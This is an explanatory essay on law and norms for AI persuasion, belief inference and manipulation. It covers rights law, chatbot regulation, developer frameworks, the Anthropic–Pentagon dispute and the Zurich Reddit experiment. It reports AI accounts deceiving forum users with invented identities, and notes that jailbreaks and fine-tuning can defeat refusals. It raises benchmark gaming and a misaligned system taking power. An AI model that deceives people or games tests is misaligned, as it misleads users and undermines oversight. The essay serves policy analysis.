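Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may limit how people practise a religion, for example to protect public safety, but the UN Human Rights Committee holds that they may never limit freedom of thought. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights makes the same distinction. Governments may, however, place proportionate limits on the right to privacy. The legality of inferring someone's beliefs therefore depends partly on whether it interferes with their freedom of thought or only with their privacy.

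In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought includes the right not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be punished for them and not to have them impermissibly altered. The case for also protecting people from having their thoughts inferred is that a right to keep silent does little to protect them if a government can work out what they think from their browsing history. In *Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that a religion entry on identity cards violated the freedom not to disclose one's religion.

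People infer each other's beliefs all the time. If every inference violated an absolute right to freedom of thought, a government researcher who estimated a town's politics from its window posters would violate that right, and nothing could justify the research. It seems more workable to read the right more narrowly, so that the state violates it when it forces people to reveal a belief or punishes them for one it has inferred. The punishment would be a violation even if the inference was wrong.

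In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court ruled in favour of a Jehovah's Witness whom Greece had convicted for trying to convert a neighbour. It distinguished ordinary religious persuasion from improper methods, such as offering material advantages or putting pressure on people in distress. Shaheed suggests considering consent, concealment, imbalances of power and harm. A company that secretly chose each reply to change a user's mind would be acting without consent, concealing its influence and exploiting an imbalance of power, but courts have yet to settle whether this breaches the right. Human rights treaties also bind governments, not companies, so a user would usually have to argue that the state had failed to protect them.

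### Neural data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used its headset. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025, and Connecticut's took effect in July 2026.

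These laws protect measurements of the nervous system, and California's definition expressly excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A company that sold a headset for detecting mood would have to treat its recordings as sensitive, but one that inferred the same mood from a customer's messages would not have to treat the result as neural data.

UNESCO's member states adopted a broader, nonbinding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It also addresses eye movements and other data that could be used to infer mental states. The AI Act can also apply to brain devices. For example, according to the European Commission, a game that uses a headset to make players unknowingly reveal intimate or financial information would be illegal if it caused significant harm.

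### Consumer law and companion chatbots

The United States has no federal ban on manipulation by AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers about something important to their choices. It can also act against practices that cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. In 2019, for example, the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica, a firm that profiled American voters with Facebook data, had deceived people by claiming its app didn't collect information that identified them. The FTC didn't base this finding on the firm's attempt to influence their votes.

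Some states regulate companion chatbots directly. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for children, including reminders at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An early version of California's bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. The final law therefore does little to stop a company from making a chatbot warmer so that lonely adults talk to it for longer.

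China's internet regulator addressed that design choice in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft forbids companies from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. Companies must also let users leave easily and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. But the draft also requires companies to assess users' emotions and dependence so that they can intervene to protect them, which would mean monitoring users closely.

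### Limits from the First Amendment

The constitutional protection of free speech limits how much further American lawmakers could go. Drug companies used pharmacy records of what each doctor prescribed to tailor their sales pitches, and Vermont passed a law restricting this. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down and held that a state may not suppress speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. A law that banned political chatbots for changing too many minds would face the same objection. The Constitution also protects many false political statements, though not misleading commercial speech.

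It is less clear whether a system optimised on users' reactions expresses anyone's views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression when the selection applies the platform's own standards, but did not decide whether this also holds for feeds that respond only to what users do. A reward model trained on clicks works much like such a feed. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was protected speech. That ruling was preliminary and came from one trial court, so it is weak evidence of what the Supreme Court would decide.

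### Four cases

The table sets out which rules come closest to covering four uses of alignment methods, and what they miss.

| Use | Closest rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Advert writer trained on clicks | EU and US consumer law | Accurate adverts selected only for clicks |
| Political chatbot trained to persuade | EU rules on political adverts and, from December 2027, on high-risk AI | Small models, and persuasion outside campaigns |
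| Companion steered towards attachment | EU ban on manipulation, US state laws on companions | Adults who become attached without serious harm |
| Text classifier that flags dissent | GDPR, EU ban on social scoring | National security |

Older consumer law is more useful than the AI Act for regulating Meta's advert-writing model. An EU regulator can act against a misleading advert without proving significant harm, whether a person or a model wrote it. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act could also apply if the model learned that people in debt click on offers of ruinous loans and the company targeted them. But Meta's model mostly made ordinary adverts slightly more effective, and none of these rules prohibits a company from choosing an accurate advert only because it gets more clicks.

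A political chatbot trained on changes in people's opinions would have to tell Europeans that it is an AI. Inventing evidence would count as a deceptive technique, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm. The advertising rules could apply if a campaign paid for the chatbot, and the high-risk rules would apply if its purpose was to influence votes. A think tank could avoid most of these rules by using a small model to argue for a policy when no vote was approaching. In the United States, the chatbot would probably have First Amendment protection, and the FTC's powers over commerce are poorly suited to political argument.

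In the European Commission's examples, a companion chatbot that makes people emotionally dependent and so encourages suicidal behaviour can be illegal. One that uses human-like warmth to be more engaging is legal if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial doesn't settle whether a steered companion would be legal, because it found no harm on average but signs of growing attachment in some users. A regulator would need evidence about those users, but the company holds their conversations.

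Whether the dissent classifier is legal depends mostly on who runs it. A European employer would need an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing data about beliefs, and an Italian one would also break the Workers' Statute. A welfare office that cut benefits because of the classifier's flags could breach the AI Act's ban on social scoring. An intelligence agency could be exempt from both the AI Act and the GDPR if its work was exclusively for national security. It would still have to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights requires safeguards, including independent authorisation, when states intercept communications in bulk.

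In the United States, private employers may not spy on union organising, but no general federal law stops them from monitoring their staff's politics. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorises it or the records serve a law enforcement purpose. But the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't cover most of the foreign students whose social media the State Department planned to review. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The judge objected to the government punishing and deterring that speech, so the ruling doesn't establish that it is illegal for the government to read it with a classifier.

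## Developers' policies and norms for researchers

Where the law leaves gaps, people depend on rules that AI companies and researchers set for themselves. Such a rule does little good if outsiders can't detect a breach, or if it binds only people who were unlikely to misuse alignment techniques anyway. People also tend to drop a rule that burdens them heavily and mainly benefits others.

### Safety frameworks

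Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the capabilities they consider dangerous and explain what they will do if a model has one. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list that September.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the level as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", causing severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. If a model reaches this level, Google's staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before release. Google calls the level "exploratory" and sets no numerical threshold for it, so outsiders can't tell whether a model that moved opinions by 12 points would reach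 it.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The April 2025 version tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be measurable and new, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

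Persuasion fits those criteria badly because its harms usually build up slowly. Google makes a similar point, but uses it to justify moderate security for the model's weights instead of dropping the category. Google's test comes before release and can delay it, whereas bans and investigations come afterwards. OpenAI still has to assess manipulation under the EU code of practice, which it signed three months after dropping the category. Anthropic wrote in the October 2024 version of its safety policy that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

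Outsiders can partly check Google's work. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that Google was releasing everything needed to rerun its human studies. But another team would have to recruit thousands of participants and still wouldn't know what result Google considers alarming. Google pays for its own tests and can change the rules without anyone else's agreement. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update was the only version published without a press release.

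The framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", so it isn't designed for cases where Google optimises its own product to influence users. Google can also release a model's weights without the recommended security if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Usage policies

Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model. The table summarises versions dated between December 2024 and October 2025.

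| Company | Political persuasion | Profiling and surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans political campaigning and lobbying | Bans profiling people or inferring sensitive attributes; national security uses need approval |
| Anthropic | Allows ordinary campaign material, but bans deception and voter targeting | Bans tracking people's communications or emotional state without consent |
| Google | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive | Bans monitoring people without their consent |
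| Meta (Llama) | Bans disinformation | Bans inferring sensitive information without legally required consent |

In September 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ban on campaign and lobbying material to uses that are "deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes" or that target voters. The narrower rule makes sense if the aim is to stop manipulation, since a campaign leaflet can be honest. But it is harder to enforce, because a monitor has to judge whether a text is deceptive and not only whether it is political.

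Companies enforce these policies by scanning conversations and closing accounts, as OpenAI did with the people promoting social media monitoring tools. Scanning works best when users reveal what they are doing, because a request to make a paragraph about housing more convincing looks the same whether it comes from a student or a covert influence operation. The public mostly learns about enforcement from reports the companies choose to publish.

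Most of this doesn't apply to models with open weights. A developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers, or close the user's account. Meta's policy still applies to Llama as a licence condition, but to enforce it Meta would have to find out about a breach and then sue. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further fine-tuning can undo safety training, so it offers little protection either.

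Usage policies also restrict customers more than they restrict the companies that write them. Meta's rules for Llama users did not stop Meta from training its own Llama model on advert clicks, and no customer policy could have prevented xAI from changing Grok's instructions.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) tested whether a contract can limit what a government does with a model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, since March 2025 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed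 to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal. The administration objected that a technology company should not control military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the department, arguing that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

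So the two sides disagreed less about illegal surveillance than about who decides what to do where the law is weak. For example, an agency might have a model combine location records bought from data brokers with public posts about politics. A promise to use the model lawfully wouldn't prevent this if the law allows it.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

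Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. The ruling did not establish a right to impose the two restrictions. Everyone agreed that the department could choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this case was decided under a broader law, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law did not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic's training of each new version gave it the means to do this. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a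 contract term, not because of the company's advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover hidden sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same pressure.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November, so the second label remains in force despite the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

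The restriction on surveillance would have been hard to enforce even if the department had accepted it. The California court found that the restriction was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see directly how the department used Claude, and it had no access to the risk scores that the monitoring software in Claude Gov recorded for prompts. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or from the department itself.

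Anthropic bore the cost of insisting on the restriction, telling the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The department had other suppliers. A contract term like this can bind a powerful customer only if competitors also insist on it or the law requires it. The dispute at least made the disagreement public, which a quiet change of terms would not have done.

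### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the best-known experiment on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with several million members. People there post an opinion for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

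The team randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had previously won deltas. The researchers also had a model choose among candidate replies before posting, a form of best-of-k selection.

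According to their draft paper, personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and fine-tuned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The draft described the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people. But the team didn't randomly assign anyone to receive a human reply, and the human figure included every quick or careless comment on the forum. The comparison between the AI conditions is sounder, and it agrees with the British political study, where personalisation added little and imitating successful conversations didn't help.

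The accounts also invented identities. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a counsellor specialising in abuse, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Users who awarded deltas to these comments may have been responding to personal experiences that never happened, so the results reflect the effects of deception as well as argument.

The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They nevertheless told the model that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. It had advised the team to justify the design better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

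The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers contacted them, and they told the forum in April 2025. They accused the team of psychological manipulation and asked the university to prevent publication. The university warned the lead researcher but at first replied that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the harm. Reddit's chief legal officer then called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish.

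The university said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Reddit's chief executive announced plans to verify that users are human. These local changes don't amount to a new international rule, but the case has become a standard example of what to avoid.

Refusing to publish removes an academic's main reward for breaking the rules, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the 18% figure. It does not protect against a company or government that never meant to publish. If a university team could post for four months without the moderators noticing, an influence operation could too, and it would not tell them afterwards.

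### Consent, debriefing and release

The eight-week chatbot experiment suggests that researchers can obtain consent and still run a realistic study. Participants knew that they might see persuasive content, but not on what subject or whether their own chatbot had a hidden goal, so they could decline the general risk without learning enough to distort the result. A warning might still put off the most suspicious people, so researchers should report how many refuse.

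This kind of consent is weaker if people can't imagine what they are agreeing to. Debriefing, which means explaining the experiment and its deceptions afterwards, can partly make up for that, as the corrective conversations did in the first conspiracy experiment. Google also debriefed participants in its manipulation studies. King says Google is looking for an ethical way to test manipulation on deeply held personal beliefs, where there would be more for a debriefing to undo. On Reddit, the researchers could identify the people they had replied to, but not everyone else who read the comments.

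Companies that experiment on their users face fewer obligations than university researchers, whose experiments are usually much smaller. In 2012 Facebook changed how many emotional posts appeared in the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether this changed what those people posted. It relied on its terms of use for consent. American rules on human research mainly cover work that the federal government funds or regulates, so a company can usually test persuasive messages on its customers without an ethics review.

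Researchers also have to decide what to release. Other teams can use Google's study materials to measure manipulation and check a company's claims. Conversations labelled with changes of opinion are riskier to release because they can also serve as training data, and the researchers who tested debaters withheld most of theirs. A finished reward model would save someone who wanted to misuse it even more work, since they would not need to collect the data or run the experiment.

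A sensible rule would be to publish the method, the prompts that critics need and the overall results, and to give the labelled conversations only to researchers who agree to conditions. Independent teams would need extra time to get access, and whoever holds the data would have to decide who qualifies.

### Whether better alignment helps misusers

All these rules are meant to control how people use the methods. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask whether developing the methods adds to the danger. Their argument concerns future systems that surpass people at virtually every intellectual task. A misaligned system of this kind may pursue its own goals and take power from humanity, while whoever controls an aligned one could use it to dominate everyone else, for example by manipulating populations into accepting them as leaders. They think the same trade-off may exist today, with less severe risks.

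They reason that a complicated plan to misuse AI needs a system that reliably follows instructions, and that alignment makes this possible. RLHF makes a model more helpful, including to people with bad intentions. Training it to refuse harmful requests counteracts this, but jailbreaks or more fine-tuning can defeat the refusals. Developers can also deliberately align a model with their own interests.

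The trade-off isn't logically necessary. A system that served everyone's interests would leave no one unprotected. A system with fixed goals would also be less useful to someone trying to misuse it than one that followed every new instruction, since a long plan requires the system's continued cooperation. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that current techniques avoid the problem, because anyone with the weights can change a model's goals again.

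They see more promise in measures that reduce both dangers, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm. They also favour research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when users try to subvert it. Their argument doesn't cover a drawback of robustness. Robustness that stops a criminal from jailbreaking a well-aligned model would also stop a citizen from getting a censored fact out of a slanted one.

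Ball and Hackemann discuss this second use when they set out the case for halting alignment research. On this view, better alignment would give governments and companies finer control over what people can find out, and jailbreaks are a safeguard against that control, much like the VPNs people use to get round internet censorship. On the same view, adults should be free to ask for what they want, and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every Word document for extremist writing.

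Ball and Hackemann reject a halt because faulty alignment already hurts people. They cite suicides linked to chatbots, the help that unprotected models could give criminals, and the greater harm that autonomous systems could do if they went wrong. A halt would also come too late to prevent the kinds of slant already in use, since changing Grok took only a new system prompt. Compliance would be voluntary, so university researchers would be more likely to stop than state censors or companies with products to sell.

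The case for stopping particular projects is stronger. For example, a more precise classifier for filtering training data would help a censor remove viewpoints. Before developing one, researchers could ask whether the safety benefit requires that precision. The answer won't always be obvious, because the same classifier might also remove instructions for making weapons.

Restricting publication is another alternative to a halt. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because people might use it to write misleading news. It released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Supporters can argue that such delays give defenders time to prepare. But the basic methods of alignment are already public, and keeping new ones secret would leave outside auditors knowing less than the companies they audit. Restriction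 makes most sense for persuasive models and labelled data, which are expensive to reproduce.

### Audits, benchmarks and impact statements

Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They also want benchmarks that let anyone test a model for political bias or missing information without the developer's help. Existing benchmarks mostly cover one country, a few subjects or the division between left and right. Ball and Hackemann propose tests that cover many countries, measure authoritarian leanings and are updated as politics changes.

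They also argue for keeping many competing providers, so that no company or country controls what everyone reads. They want more serious impact statements too, in which researchers discuss the possible harms of their work. An analysis they cite found that most such statements at a major AI conference in 2020 were superficial and stressed the benefits. The guidelines for the conference that accepted their own paper offered a stock sentence for work whose effects are "well established".

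The table compares these proposals with a halt and with restricted publication.

| Norm | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Who bears the cost? | Does it bind likely misusers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to auditors | Yes, if auditors can check the records | Developers | Only where a government enforces it and isn't the misuser |
| Suppression benchmarks | They detect slants directly | Whoever builds and updates them | No, but they can expose misusers |
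| Many providers | Yes, market shares are mostly visible | Regulators and smaller companies | No, but users can leave |
| Impact statements | Reviewers can spot stock phrases, not insincerity | Researchers | No, censors don't have to publish |
| Restricted publication | Leaks are visible, private sharing isn't | Independent researchers | Only those without their own data |
| Halt to alignment research | Only if the work becomes public | Users who lose protection | No |

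Benchmarks are best suited to the first question because they work even if the developer is hostile. A tester could ask a model about the same event in several languages and compare the answers with a list of established facts. Repeating the questions weekly would also catch a sudden change to the system prompt.

A developer could train a model to answer a benchmark's published questions well while slanting its other answers, so testers would have to keep some questions secret. They would also need to justify their list of facts, especially when governments dispute it, and check what the model leaves out as well as what it gets wrong. Even a good benchmark would detect only slanted answers, not a company selecting replies for their effect on users or an agency using a model to sort citizens by their opinions.
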